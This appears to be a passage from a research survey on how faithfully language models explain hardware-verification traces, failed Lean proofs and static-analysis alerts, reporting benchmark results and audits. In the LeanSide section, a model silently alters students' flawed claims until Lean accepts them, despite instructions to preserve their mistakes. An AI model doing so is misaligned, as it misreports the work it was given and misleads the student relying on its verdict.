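A larger benchmark supports the finding about time. Liu, Cummings and Vadlamudi (2026), in *WaveformQA*, asked four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, 360 questions about simulation traces from five open-source processors. A program computed the right answers from the traces. Sonnet 4.6 answered about 81% of the questions correctly when the trace fitted into its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Questions about order went much worse:

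| Task | Share of wrong answers, four models together |
|---|---|
| List several signals in the order in which they next change | about 95% |
| Say which of several signals changes last after an event | about 69% |
| Give a signal's value a set number of cycles after an event | about 65% |

These rates are rough because there were only 15 questions of each kind, and a list with two signals swapped presumably counted as wrong. The traces also came from ordinary runs rather than failures, and stronger models have appeared since. Still, as in the Edinburgh results, the models read values fairly well but tended to get the timing of events wrong.

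Misreading the property seems to be a smaller problem. *LLMs as verification oracles for Solidity* (2025) tested GPT-4 and GPT-5 on a related task. The models judged whether blockchain programs satisfy given properties and came up with their own counterexamples when they thought a program did not. The researchers hand-graded the answers to 121 tasks for GPT-4 and 304 for GPT-5, and found that the models rarely misunderstood the property.

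### Why some systems shorten the trace first

The processors in WaveformQA have between 338 and 4,185 signals. The trace was too long for Sonnet 4.6 to process on 20% of the questions, and for the older Sonnet 4.5 on 80%. When the trace did fit, Sonnet 4.6's accuracy still fell with length, from 81.9% at 5,000 value changes to 73.6% at 30,000. The number of signals had no consistent effect on accuracy.

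Giving a model more data can make it worse at debugging. *ChipBench* (2026) compares how well models debug a circuit with and without the complete waveform file in the prompt. Adding the file improved results for 8 models and worsened them for 13. The format may be part of the reason. The standard waveform file replaces each signal name with a short code such as `!` and records a value only when it changes, so a reader has to look back to find a signal's current value. When Liu and colleagues regrouped the same data by signal and restored the names, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error rate fell from 67.9% to 21.2%.

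CIll, a system that helps a model checker finish difficult proofs, removes irrelevant values before a model reads the trace. As Su, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *CIll*, explain, it works mainly with counterexamples from the induction step, which may start in a state that the circuit never enters. The model, ChatGPT-5.2, studies such a trace and proposes an extra assertion that would rule it out. A raw trace gives a value to every signal, including many that have nothing to do with the failure. CIll reduces it in these steps:

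1. Take two consecutive states of the trace, *s* and *s′*, with the inputs *y* that came between them.
2. Ask a solver whether *s* and *y* could lead to any state other than *s′*. They cannot, because the state and inputs together determine what the circuit does next.
3. Look at which values in *s* the solver needed to establish this. Keep those and drop the rest, which could have been anything without changing the outcome.
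4. Move back one state and repeat, with the reduced *s* as the new target.

Suppose the target in the request trace is `ack` = 0 at cycle 3. At cycle 2, `busy` = 1 is enough to force this, so the method removes `req` and `ack` at that cycle. This leaves a short chain of values, each of which follows from the one before. But because the method analyzes the circuit as given, it keeps `busy` = 1 for determining the target and cannot detect that this value is wrong.

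These steps reduce the number of values per cycle but leave the number of cycles unchanged. So when a proposed assertion turns out to be false, CIll also runs several searches to different depths and gives the model the shortest counterexamples. The model requests the data it needs instead of receiving the whole file. One command searches for signals by name, and another returns the values of chosen signals over time.

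Su and colleagues tried CIll on 76 checks of three processor cores that existing engines had failed to settle within five hours. It proved 43 of them, one only after the time limit, using simpler operations in place of multiplication and division. The 33 it failed to prove belong to a core that processes data one bit at a time, where even the shortest counterexample can run to nearly 100 cycles. The results show that the model often got something useful out of the reduced traces, but nobody graded its diagnoses. A wrong diagnosis does little harm in CIll because the model checker tests each proposed assertion and the model can try again, whereas an engineer who reads a wrong explanation has no such check.

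Yang, Lobov and Karpati (2026), in *Back to the Future*, took querying further by loading the whole trace into a database. With Gemini 2.5 Pro writing the queries, their system answered 95.33% of 150 questions correctly. The same model scored about 79% in WaveformQA when it had to read the traces itself, although the questions there were different and often harder. Most of Yang and colleagues' questions were lookups, such as when a signal first takes a certain value (100% correct) or what its value is at a given time (95%). They leave tracing causes through several steps for future work. A database can stop a model from misreading `busy` at cycle 2, but the model still has to decide to look up that value.

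### From the location of a fault to its cause

*A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) strictly separates locating a bug from explaining it, and both from repairing it. For example, "Look at the code that drives `busy`" tells an engineer where to search, while "The start-up task holds `busy` at 1 for a cycle too long, so the acknowledgement misses its deadline" explains how that code produced the failure. A system can point to the right line for the wrong reason, and a good diagnosis can still lead to a bad fix.

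FVDebug, Nvidia's debugging system, tries to find the cause of a failure. It starts at the failed assertion and queries a commercial model checker to find which earlier values produced each value. It works backwards through 20 cycles by default and builds a graph of causes, merging events that it reaches by more than one route. A language model then goes through the graph level by level, with the relevant code and specification in its prompt. It gives each event a suspicion score between 0 and 1 and labels it a root cause or a symptom.

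Bai and colleagues require the model to argue both for and against a signal being suspicious, and they illustrate why with a circuit that adds up incoming numbers. Its signal `ready_add` should be 1 when there is a new number to add, but the code had the condition backwards. When the model was asked only whether the signal's behaviour indicated a bug, it computed the value from the code, found that it matched the trace and reported no problem. When it had to argue both sides, it identified that the condition itself made no sense.

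Each suspicious event is the starting point for a hypothesis. The model repeatedly picks a neighbouring event that might support or refute the hypothesis, reads the evidence and adjusts its confidence. It stops working on a hypothesis when its confidence reaches 0.9 or the rounds run out. It then ranks all the hypotheses by whether they would be enough to explain the failure, how good the evidence is, how clear the mechanism is, whether they suggest a fix and whether they are coherent.

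Bai and colleagues tested FVDebug on 38 hardware failures with known fixes, using OpenAI's o3-mini throughout:

| Method | Score of best hypothesis (0 to 1) | First fix works | At least one of five fixes works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace, code and assertion in one prompt | 0.783 | 60.5% | 65.8% |
| Trace rearranged as a list in time order | 0.474 | 63.2% | 81.6% |
| FVDebug without the exploration of hypotheses | 0.795 | 64.3% | 82.1% |
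| Full FVDebug | 0.956 | 71.1% | 86.8% |

The 0.956 is a model judge's rating of how well the best hypothesis matched the known answer, regardless of where FVDebug ranked it. It doesn't mean that 95.6% of the explanations were correct, and an engineer who reads the report doesn't know which hypothesis is the best. The figures for fixes are more reliable, because the model checker re-verified each repaired circuit.

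The rearranged list gave much worse hypotheses than the single prompt, but it more often produced at least one working fix among its five. A system can evidently repair a circuit without explaining the failure well. Zheng and colleagues make the more general point that when a patch passes the available checks, this doesn't validate every step of the explanation that came with it.

FVDebug's sample report on the adding circuit identifies the real bug but cites false evidence for it. The top hypothesis, with a confidence of 48.5%, is a vague one about control logic further upstream. The real bug, a backwards condition in `ready_add`, comes second with 46.9%. The evidence listed for it includes the claim that `valid_in` = 0 keeps the circuit from finishing its sum. But in the code quoted in the same report, `valid_in` = 0 sets `ready_add` to 1, which would let the circuit finish. An engineer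 who checked that evidence might well discard the correct hypothesis.

Scores dropped on larger designs. On two failures from CVA6, an open-source processor, the best hypothesis averaged 0.713, and Bai and colleagues did not attempt automatic fixes. They also ran FVDebug on two of Nvidia's own failures, in designs of more than half a million lines of code. Each took between four and just over six minutes, and an expert judged one diagnosis an excellent match with their own and the other a strong match. Both faults lay outside the circuit. One testbench (the code that checks the circuit) counted data incorrectly, and the other failure came from a missing restriction on the inputs. It is encouraging that FVDebug recognised this kind of fault, which the Edinburgh traces did not include, but two cases picked by the system's developers are weak evidence of how often it would do so.

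*RTLDetective* (Javidnia, Zhang and Koushanfar, 2026) changes the suspected cause in simulation and checks the result, a test that none of the scores above include. A small model reads the specification and predicts what values certain internal signals should have had in the cycles before the failure. The simulator reruns the circuit with those values forced onto the signals. The system accepts the prediction if the failed check now passes and no earlier check breaks.

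In the request trace, forcing `busy` to 0 at cycle 2 removes the failure. Forcing `ack` to 1 at cycle 3 would also remove it, although `ack` only propagates the error. RTLDetective therefore looks for a signal whose value differs from the prediction but whose inputs match theirs. This excludes `ack`, because its input `busy` was already wrong. The system then forces only the remaining candidate to check whether that removes the failure.

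Like any counterfactual test, this one shows that a value contributed to the failure, but not that the value was wrong. The system relies on the small model's interpretation of the specification to decide which values are wrong. If the model predicted `busy` = 0 at cycle 1, where the designer wanted 1, that prediction would also pass the simulation.

Javidnia and colleagues counted RTLDetective's repairs but did not grade the explanations. With a 30-billion-parameter model writing the repairs, RTLDetective fixed 167 of 194 faulty designs (86.1%), compared with 72.2% for the best rival. More than half of the faults were syntax errors. RTLDetective fixed 61 of the 81 functional bugs, and they attribute 7.4 percentage points of that success rate to the search for the cause.

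### Exact answers for simpler questions

Human graders are slow and model judges make mistakes, but a model checker can compute the right answer for some statements. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) uses one to grade statements about decision problems, in which an agent observes the current state and picks an action, and chance partly determines the next state. People have begun to ask language models why an automated agent chose a particular action. The answers contain claims such as "this move is the safest", and a probabilistic model checker can calculate whether they are true.

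One query concerns a five-by-five grid with an exit at (4,4) and a trap at (2,3). The agent stands at (1,3), beside the trap, and the language model has to rank the moves up, down, left and right from best to worst. For each move, the model checker computes the highest probability of still reaching the exit after it. If these probabilities are 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.1, a correct answer puts the 0.9 move first and the 0.1 move last, with the two equal moves in either order.

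Other queries ask for only the best or worst action, or for the chance of success from a given state. Some ask which of two states is safer, whether a group of states contains a dead end, or whether every successful run must pass through a particular state.

Gross and Spieker tested three open-weight models in seven environments, including a slippery frozen lake, a river-crossing puzzle, a factory schedule and a dam. They chose difficult states, 20 for each type of query. Qwen3.5 passed 85% of the tests and Gemma 4 31B passed 70%. Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, passed 43%, below the 51% that random answers scored. On randomly chosen states, its pass rate rose to 55%, about the same as guessing.

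Performance also depended heavily on the environment. Qwen3.5 passed 99% of the tests on the river-crossing puzzle and 59% on the factory schedule. On average, the models scored lowest on spotting a dead end in a group of states (59%) and naming the worst action (60%).

These statements are only parts of an explanation of a counterexample. The models read a text description of the environment and answered in a fixed format, without having to interpret a trace or explain a failure. Gross and Spieker regard passing as necessary for a faithful explanation, because a model that can't tell which move is worst can't correctly explain why an agent avoided it. A model that can tell must still select the relevant facts and connect them correctly. The scores may also be less stable than the exact marking suggests, since rewording the description of an environment can change them.

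## How accurately do they explain proof states and failing proofs?

A Lean proof state contains no counterexample, so anyone explaining a failed proof has to work out whether the goal is false or the user chose the wrong way to prove it.

Suppose a user has a natural number *n* and a hypothesis `h` that *n* is greater than 0, and wants to show that subtracting 1 and adding it back gives *n*:

```
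n : Nat
h : n > 0
⊢ n - 1 + 1 = n
```

The user tries `ring`, a tactic that proves equations from the ordinary laws of addition and multiplication, and it fails. Lean's natural numbers include no negatives, so subtraction stops at zero and 0 − 1 is 0. For this reason `ring` treats `n - 1` as an arbitrary quantity unrelated to `n`. It also ignores hypotheses. A faithful explanation would be:

> `ring` fails because subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, which makes the equation false for n = 0. The hypothesis `h` excludes that case, so the goal is true, but `ring` does not use hypotheses.

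The tactic `omega`, which handles linear arithmetic on whole numbers, does use hypotheses, and it closes the goal:

```
example (n : Nat) (h : n > 0) : n - 1 + 1 = n := by
  omega
```

The explanation "The statement is false, since *n* may be 0" is right about the odd behaviour of subtraction, because at 0 the left side is 0 − 1 + 1 = 1. But `h` rules out that case. A user who believes the explanation might add a hypothesis that is already there, or give up on a true theorem. Without `h`, the explanation would be correct and `ring` would fail in the same way. The failure alone therefore doesn't show whether the statement is false, so the explanation has to take the hypotheses into account.

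### Blaming the mathematics or the Lean code

Lean's error messages often don't show why a proof failed. In *Compile to Compress* (2026), the messages "linarith failed to find a contradiction", "unknown identifier" and "unsolved goals" together account for just over half of one proving model's failures on 244 competition problems. The tactic `linarith` tries to prove an inequality by assuming the opposite and looking for a contradiction, so its message means only that it found no proof. Many of the failed proofs in *MathAdv* (2026) start from a reasonable idea but break because a step is missing, a tactic is unsuitable or a lemma doesn't exist.

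In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had a model diagnose thousands of failed proofs to create training data for software that checks proofs written in English. One model wrote each proof in steps without feedback from Lean, pairing every English sentence with Lean code. When Lean rejected a step, another model read the error message and assigned the failure to one of ten classes, six for mathematical mistakes and four for faults in the Lean code.

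They then had Claude Opus 5 audit some of the rejected steps without seeing the classifications. It judged whether each step's mathematics was correct and justified.

| Fault assigned by the model | Class | Steps with sound mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Lean code | Rewriting in the wrong direction | 28 of 30 |
| Lean code | Misapplied theorem | 26 of 30 |
| Lean code | Other | 26 of 30 |
| Lean code | Automatic tactic used on a goal it cannot close | 23 of 30 |
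| Mathematics | Unjustified assumption | 13 of 30 |
| Mathematics | Invalid bound in an inequality | 13 of 30 |

If the auditor is right, the model was usually correct when it attributed a failure to the Lean code, but 26 of the 60 steps it called mathematically wrong were sound. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think the Lean code for most of these 26 failed for formal reasons. The auditor is also a model, and no mathematician checked its judgements, so the 43% error rate is only a rough estimate. Still, it suggests that models are prone to the mistake in the wrong explanation above, which treats a failed tactic as evidence that the statement is false.

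A failed tactic can also reveal a real mathematical error. In one LeanPRM proof, `ring` fails because the step asserts a false algebraic identity.

The distinction matters because the two kinds of fault need different repairs. *Magenta* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a model judge to decide whether a failed proof needs new mathematics or only new Lean code. On one competition problem, the system's initial answer was wrong, so attempts to prove it in Lean were bound to fail until the system revised the answer. The full system solved all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, while repeated independent attempts solved one. But the independent attempts also lacked Lean's error messages, so this comparison doesn't show how often the judge identified the fault correctly.

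*FaithSieve* (2026), which uses Lean to evaluate proofs written in English, treats a failed or timed-out Lean proof as inconclusive. An explanation can likewise make clear that the attempt failed and that the goal may still be true.

### LeanSide: from English to Lean and back

Human experts have graded explanations of Lean errors in one classroom system. Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *LeanSide*, built it for an advanced undergraduate course in linear algebra, so that students who don't know Lean could have it check their proofs. The system works in four stages:

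1. A model splits the student's proof into small claims and resolves ambiguities, such as what a "hence" refers to.
2. A model translates each claim into a Lean statement, without a proof.
3. A model tries to prove each statement, using Lean's error messages to correct itself and a library of lemmas prepared for the course. If it proves them all, it tries to combine them into a proof of the whole problem.
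4. A model translates the Lean statements and any remaining error messages back into English.

The student sees an English version of each claim, either marked as verified or shown with an error message. Guo and colleagues withheld the student's proof from the model in the last stage to find out how useful Lean's output would be without a model acting as tutor.

Two researchers familiar with the material reviewed 137 proofs that students submitted during the study, and the course instructor settled disagreements. Of the proofs, 56 were fully correct, 57 contained at least one wrong step, and 24 were correct but incomplete.

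| What the experts checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct steps translated faithfully | 1,020 of 1,038 |
| Wrong steps translated faithfully | 95 of 117 |
| Correct, faithfully translated steps marked as wrong | 40 of 1,020 |
| Fully correct proofs marked as containing an error | 11 of 56 |
| Fully correct proofs marked as incomplete | 4 of 56 |
| Error messages about a step that identified what was wrong | 61 of 97 |
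| Error messages about an incomplete proof that identified what was wrong | 3 of 13 |

The system translated 19% of wrong steps unfaithfully, compared with 2% of correct ones. Nearly all of these errors occurred when translating into Lean. In 12 cases, the model silently corrected a small slip, such as a missing transpose that left the dimensions of two multiplied matrices mismatched. Lean rejects such statements, so the model changed them until Lean accepted them, even though it was instructed to preserve the student's mistakes. The model also turned some vague sentences into stronger claims than the student had meant.

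The verdict could be wrong even when the translation was faithful. Sometimes the system failed to prove a valid claim because the student had taken an unusual route that the lemma library didn't cover. Other times the student hadn't stated a matrix's dimensions, and the system treated the matrix as a single real number. Only 4% of correct steps were affected, but proofs averaged about eight steps, and the system marked 11 of the 56 correct proofs (20%) as containing an error. Among faithfully translated steps, the experts found only one wrong step that the system had accepted. The system doesn't check restatements of known facts, and it had misclassified this step as one.

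The explanations were the weakest part. Even when the system correctly flagged a step as wrong, its message often didn't identify the mistake. The 61 of 97 figure doesn't purely measure faithfulness to Lean's output, though, because the experts judged whether a message identified the mistake as a human collaborator would. A message could report Lean's error correctly and still fail this test. Lean often failed on a small technical obligation within what the student regarded as a single step, and the message then described that obligation.

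According to one message, the norm ‖*Q*‖ "is not a defined operation" for a rectangular matrix. Guo and colleagues count the message as accurate but hard to understand. It is misleading as a statement about mathematics, however, because rectangular matrices have several norms. Lean's mathematical library has no default norm for them, so the user has to specify one. The student rejected the message at first and accepted it only after a web search returned the names of particular norms.

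A model that could see the student's proof might do better. On one problem where LeanSide's message confused a student, Guo and colleagues gave ChatGPT the same proof, and it identified the flaw at a higher level. This is only one example, and giving the model more freedom also allows it to produce explanations that Lean's output doesn't support.

LeanSide's hints did much better than its error messages. The experts approved of 11 of the 13 hints for a student's next step. The hints came from lemmas written to match the course's grading scheme, so they were already at the right level of detail.

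### What students did with the feedback

Guo and colleagues observed 23 students, each in a two-hour session with about 90 minutes for writing and revising proofs. The students could search the web but not use chatbots. In 52 of 87 revisions, about 60%, they made progress. In 25 they got stuck or went in a wrong direction, and in 11 they resubmitted the proof or added detail to help the system. (These counts add up to 88, so one of the published figures must be off.)

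Clear and accurate error messages led to 23 of the successful revisions. One student had overlooked a constraint and claimed that a maximum was at least the largest eigenvalue. The student changed strategy after the message showed that the constraint made this false. Another message, that a rectangular matrix can't be squared, revealed a slip the experts had missed.

Unfaithful translations sometimes helped too. In 11 revisions, students noticed that the English version differed from what they had written and realised their own was wrong. In three other cases, they missed the difference and wasted a revision. This usually happened when the system had proved the altered claim and marked it green, because students looked first at the steps with error messages.

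Of 25 unproductive revisions, 16 followed feedback that was accurate but hard to understand. In another 7, the student had no overall strategy, and feedback on one step couldn't provide one. One student submitted little more than the given conditions and got an error about a "conjugate transpose", although the course used only real numbers. The student resubmitted the same text and received a useful hint, so the same proof can produce quite different explanations from one run to the next.

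The students were generally good at recognizing the system's mistakes. They agreed with the experts on 83% of the unfaithful translations and 99% of the inaccurate feedback. One student explained that a single step is much easier to check than a whole proof, so an error message on a clearly correct step had to be the system's fault. These students knew the mathematics and had written the proofs themselves, which gave them an advantage over an engineer reading about an unfamiliar circuit.

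Of the 23 students, 20 said they learned nothing they needed from reading the Lean code beyond what the interface already showed. The other three learned something from the English comments in the code. One of them discovered that a step had passed only because both sides of the equation reduced to 0, not for the reason the student had in mind.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many revisions would have succeeded with an ordinary chatbot or with no feedback. The participants were volunteers from one course, and most studied computer science.

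### Training a model to write diagnoses

LeanSide used prompts to turn Lean's errors into English. Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026) instead trained models for the task in *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*. Their dataset, APRIL, contains 260,125 failing Lean proofs. Each comes with Lean's error message, the proof state at the point of failure, a corrected proof, a short explanation of the error and a suggested fix.

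They made the failures by damaging 39,492 working proofs. In about 60% of cases, they replaced a theorem with a similar one whose conditions or conclusion didn't quite fit. In others, they swapped one tactic for a related one, like replacing `omega` with `ring` in the example above, or had a model rewrite one or more lines. They kept only the versions that Lean rejected.

DeepSeek-V3 wrote the explanations. For swapped theorems and tactics, which make up 83% of the dataset, its prompt included what Wang and colleagues call a "cheatsheet" that identified the original theorem or line. This makes it easy to name the change that broke the proof, but doesn't guarantee a correct account of why Lean rejected the result. Wang and colleagues used Lean to confirm that the damaged proofs fail and the corrected ones work, but they describe no check of the explanations.

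Another problem is that the model learns from explanations written with the answer key but has to explain new failures without it. A broken proof can often be repaired in several ways, and Lean's error message may not indicate which theorem the original proof used. Training may therefore teach the model to sound certain about a cause that can't be determined from the failing proof and its error message.

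Training greatly improved repair. Wang and colleagues tested models on 1,835 new failures, with one attempt at each:

| Model | Before training | Trained on repairs and explanations | Trained on repairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.1% | 27.4% | 31.2% |
| Kimina-Prover-8B | 11.1% | 31.9% | 36.9% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 15.5% | 34.6% | 36.7% |

All three models repaired fewer proofs, by 2 to 5 percentage points, when they also learned to write explanations. Their improvement at repair therefore came from the examples of corrected proofs.

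To test whether the trained model's explanations were useful, Wang and colleagues gave them to DeepSeek along with the failing proofs. DeepSeek repaired 29% of the proofs with these explanations and 4% with explanations from the untrained Qwen model. DeepSeek and the trained model together also did better than either alone. The trained model's explanations clearly helped, but perhaps only by naming the right theorem, since the training explanations for swapped theorems contrasted the wrong theorem with the right one. Naming the right theorem helps with the repair even if the reason given for the failure is false.

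### Does a successful repair confirm the diagnosis?

In Lean, as in hardware, a working repair can come with a wrong diagnosis. Suppose a model says of the subtraction example, "The equation is false for *n* = 0, so that case needs separate treatment." It splits the proof into the case of zero and the case of a positive number, and finishes both with `omega`:

```
example (n : Nat) (h : n > 0) : n - 1 + 1 = n := by
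  cases n <;> omega
```

Lean accepts this, and the user may wrongly conclude that the zero case was the obstacle. `h` had already excluded that case, and the only mistake was using `ring` instead of `omega`, which would have been enough on its own.

Models can also learn to repair proofs without learning to explain them. *OProver* (2026) describes a prover that receives its previous failed attempt, Lean's raw error message and some related proofs. It is trained to produce the repaired proof and is never graded on diagnosing the failure during training. It proves 93.3% of a standard set of competition problems within 32 attempts per problem.

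A failed repair is equally weak evidence against a diagnosis. A model may correctly identify that `h` excludes zero and then cite a nonexistent lemma in the repair, a common error in *MathAdv*. Testing a diagnosis requires checking its claims directly, for example by proving in Lean that *n* = 0 contradicts `h`.

### Checking a counterexample before the model reasons from it

Better evidence can also improve a model's diagnosis. For Rust programs, *ExVerus* gives the model concrete values that break the proof. The raw solver output is of little use for this. For a short function that finds the largest number in a list, the output ran to 3,130 lines and described a list of 1,681 elements, most of them without values.

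ExVerus instead has a model write a small query in terms of the program's own variables. The model may simplify, for example by assuming that the list has only two elements. For the same function, the solver then returned a list containing −1 twice, with the loop at position 1 and a current maximum of 0. A programmer can read that, but the model may have mistranslated the program when it wrote the query. If the failed check concerns a loop invariant, ExVerus therefore tests the values before using them:

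1. Copy the body of the loop into a separate function.
2. Turn the invariants into assertions, placed both before and after the body.
3. Set the variables to the values in the counterexample.
4. Run Verus and see which assertion fails.

If the original error was that the invariant doesn't hold when the loop begins, the assertion before the body should fail. If the error was that a pass through the loop breaks the invariant, the assertion before the body should hold and the one after it should fail.

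For the counting loop with the faulty invariant 0 ≤ *i* < *n*, the values *n* = 3 and *i* = 2 are a valid counterexample because they satisfy the invariant before the pass, but adding 1 gives *i* = 3, which violates it. ExVerus would reject *n* = 3 and *i* = 7 because they already violate the invariant before the pass.

This test cannot show that the program ever reaches the values. For example, a loop might start with *i* = 0 and add 2 on each pass, with the invariant *i* ≠ 3. The invariant is true because *i* is always even. But *i* = 1 also satisfies it, and one pass takes *i* to 3, so the counterexample passes the test. The right repair is to add an invariant that *i* is even, but a model that treated *i* = 1 as reachable would wrongly discard *i* ≠ 3. ExVerus still relies on a model to determine whether the program can reach the values.

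The table gives the share of proofs completed on two sets of programs:

| Method | VerusBench, DeepSeek-V3.1 | VerusBench, Sonnet 4.5 | HumanEval, DeepSeek-V3.1 | HumanEval, Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error messages only | 60.3% | 83.6% | 11.8% | 29.4% |
| Counterexamples without validation or specialised repair prompts | 64.4% | 84.9% | 17.6% | 29.4% |
| Full ExVerus | 71.9% | 88.4% | 17.6% | 41.2% |

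The full system did best or tied for best in each column, but the comparison removes validation and the specialised repair prompts together, so it doesn't show how much validation contributed.

A further experiment, on 187 proofs that each needed a change to just one invariant, isolates the value of the counterexamples a little better. Among the proposed repairs that ruled out at least one validated counterexample, 64% passed verification, compared with 39% of those that ruled out none, so validated counterexamples are useful for choosing between repairs. These results do not show how often the model correctly judged whether the program could reach the values, which a programmer reading its diagnosis would need to know.

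## How accurately do they explain static-analysis alerts?

An alert gives a path but no values, so anyone explaining it has to work out whether some run of the program can produce the fault. One such run is enough evidence to confirm the alert, while dismissing it as a false alarm means claiming that no such run exists.

In the database alert described earlier, a visitor's text enters at line 12 and runs as part of a command at line 23. An engineer can confirm the alert with one input, `1 OR 1=1`, which returns every user's record. Suppose instead that a model writes, "This is a false alarm, because line 15 rejects any `id` that contains anything other than digits." That reason is sufficient only if every route from line 12 to line 23 passes through line 15 and the check works for every possible string. The explanation may be right, but it can be persuasive even if no one has checked the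 other routes.

A false confirmation wastes an engineer's time, while a false dismissal hides a real fault. Yet people mostly want models to dismiss alerts, because so many are false. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) cites earlier work in which more than 76% of security alerts were unrelated to a real vulnerability. A filter that dismissed all of those alerts would be right more than 76% of the time and miss every vulnerability. For the same reason, the 93–94% accuracy that *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports for the best method in an industrial setting doesn't by itself show how many real faults the method dismissed.

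### What models dismiss

In *Sifting the Noise*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) counted both kinds of mistake. They asked agents, models that can open files and run commands over several steps, whether each alert was real. In one typical false alarm, a program stores a visitor's text in a table under one key, then runs a command using harmless text stored under another key. The analysers CodeQL and Semgrep raise an alert because they don't track which key holds which text. A person reading the code can see that the visitor's text never reaches the command.

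Most of the alerts came from the OWASP Benchmark, a set of small web programs, about half of which have a planted vulnerability. At least one of four analysers flagged 1,303 of the 1,325 harmless programs (98.3%). The best agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4, reduced this to 6.3%, but it also dismissed about 22% of the vulnerable programs on which it completed a run (314 of 1,411). Xiong and Zhang graded only the verdicts, but any argument that those 314 programs were safe must have contained a false claim or a gap.

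The trade-off was starker on a sample of 50 alerts from real Java projects. One GPT-5 agent recognised 93.3% of the false alarms, the highest share, but its other results imply that it dismissed two thirds of the real vulnerabilities. A DeepSeek agent dismissed no real vulnerabilities but recognised only 39% of the false alarms. Newer models may do better on both measures.

Some of the agents' mistakes came from explaining the wrong problem. They confirmed alerts for weak cryptography by pointing to nearby code that printed error details to the visitor. Printing such details is a weakness, but not the one the analyser had reported, so the explanation was wrong about the alert even where it described the code accurately.

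Accuracy depended heavily on how much of the program the model could see. A Claude Sonnet 4 agent was right on 96% of 50 alerts from C and C++ projects, but on only 44% when Xiong and Zhang stopped it from following references into other files. It answered "unknown" for every alert it no longer got right, which is the appropriate answer when the evidence is missing.

### The Carnegie Mellon audit

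A correct verdict can still come with a false explanation. Hu, Ahir and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tested this in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026), using 64 C functions containing a use-after-free, a fault in which a program uses memory after releasing it. Four models judged each function and its patched version, and explained their verdicts in prose. Two security experts then checked the verdicts, any outside knowledge the models cited, and whether the reasoning was based on the code the models were given.

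| Model | Correct verdicts | Pairs with both versions flagged | Responses citing outside knowledge | Responses with ungrounded assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60% | 44% | 2% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 33% | 0% | 28% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 46% | 58% | 0% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59% | 42% | 44% | 34% |

Half of the functions were vulnerable, so guessing would get 50% right. The models also rarely named the right kind of fault, identifying a use-after-free in only 3–16% of the vulnerable functions. GPT-5.5 had the highest share, 16%, but its other figures imply that it flagged about 69% of those functions as vulnerable. So it described some other fault in most of the functions it correctly flagged.

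According to Hu and colleagues, about 60% of the correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims. Their published table omits this figure, so it is unclear how it varies between models or how many of the claims were false. An unverifiable claim may be true. For example, a model may correctly infer what a function does from its name without access to the code.

In 19–34% of responses, the model made ungrounded assumptions of this sort about unseen functions or a project's conventions. In one mistaken dismissal, Sonnet 5 declared the Linux function `disk_seqf_stop` safe because, by "an accepted kernel convention", the kernel always calls it with valid data. But entry *CVE-2016-7910* in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a public database of known vulnerabilities, describes a use-after-free in this function. An attacker can exploit it because the stop operation may run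 even when the matching start operation has failed. The way the kernel normally calls the function doesn't rule out that case.

Two of the numbers in the paper's text don't match its table. The text reports that models flagged both versions in up to 80% of pairs, but the highest figure in the table is 58%. The text also reports that claims based on outside knowledge were wrong 55–61% of the time, but the table gives an error rate only for Sonnet 5 (61%), because GPT-5.5 cited outside knowledge fewer than three times and the other two models never did. The Sonnet 5 rate covers its citations of vulnerability records and can't be extended to the other three models.

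Even the paper's example of a wrong citation is doubtful. Sonnet 5 flagged both versions of a function in KVM, the Linux kernel's virtualisation code, and cited CVE-2019-6974. Hu and colleagues count this as an error because, they say, the record concerns a reference-counting defect and not a use-after-free. But according to NVD's *CVE-2019-6974*, the reference-counting defect caused a use-after-free in that function. According to NVD's *CVE-2016-10150*, the function also had an earlier use-after-free, which affected kernels before version 4.8.13. If the two versions come from the fix for the earlier fault, Sonnet 5 cited the wrong record but may have been right to flag the patched version, since the later fault affected kernels before version 4.20.8.

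### A right verdict based on an old comment

Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a function that removes an entry from a cache. In simplified form:

```
1  e = cache_lookup(cache, key);
2  cache_remove(cache, key);    // removes entry e
3  e->refs = e->refs - 1;
4  if (e->refs == 0) {
5      free(e->name);
6      free(e);
7  }
8  audit_log(key, e->name);
```

The field `refs` counts how many parts of the program are still using the entry. When the count reaches 0, lines 5 and 6 free the entry's memory, and line 8 then reads the name from that freed memory, which is the use-after-free.

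The comment on line 2 is out of date. The code for `cache_remove` shows that it now only deletes the key from an index and does not free the entry's memory. The model relied on the comment and wrongly identified line 2 as the release of `e` and line 3 as the use-after-free. Its verdict of "vulnerable" and the type of fault it gave were correct.

A developer who trusted this explanation might move line 2 to the end of the function. That would cure the imaginary fault on line 3, but line 8 would still read released memory. A check of the verdict alone would count the model's answer as a success. (Hu and colleagues went on to build an automated auditor for such explanations.)

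Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond True or False*, measured how often models name the wrong root cause. Ten older models judged 114 real vulnerabilities and their patches under two prompts. Of their 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) came with a root cause that didn't match the known one. A model judge marked the root causes, and experts who re-marked a sample found it wrong on 9% of the mismatches and 1.5% of the matches. The 2,394 verdicts include correct ones on patched code, where the models had no fault to explain, so the share of wrong root causes among correctly flagged vulnerabilities is presumably higher.

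This figure is lower than the 60% from Carnegie Mellon partly because Lu and colleagues used an easier test, accepting any explanation that got the root cause right, even if it contained other mistakes. In one failure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called a function vulnerable but blamed a harmless `sprintf` call and described the `strncpy` call that caused the fault as "good practice".

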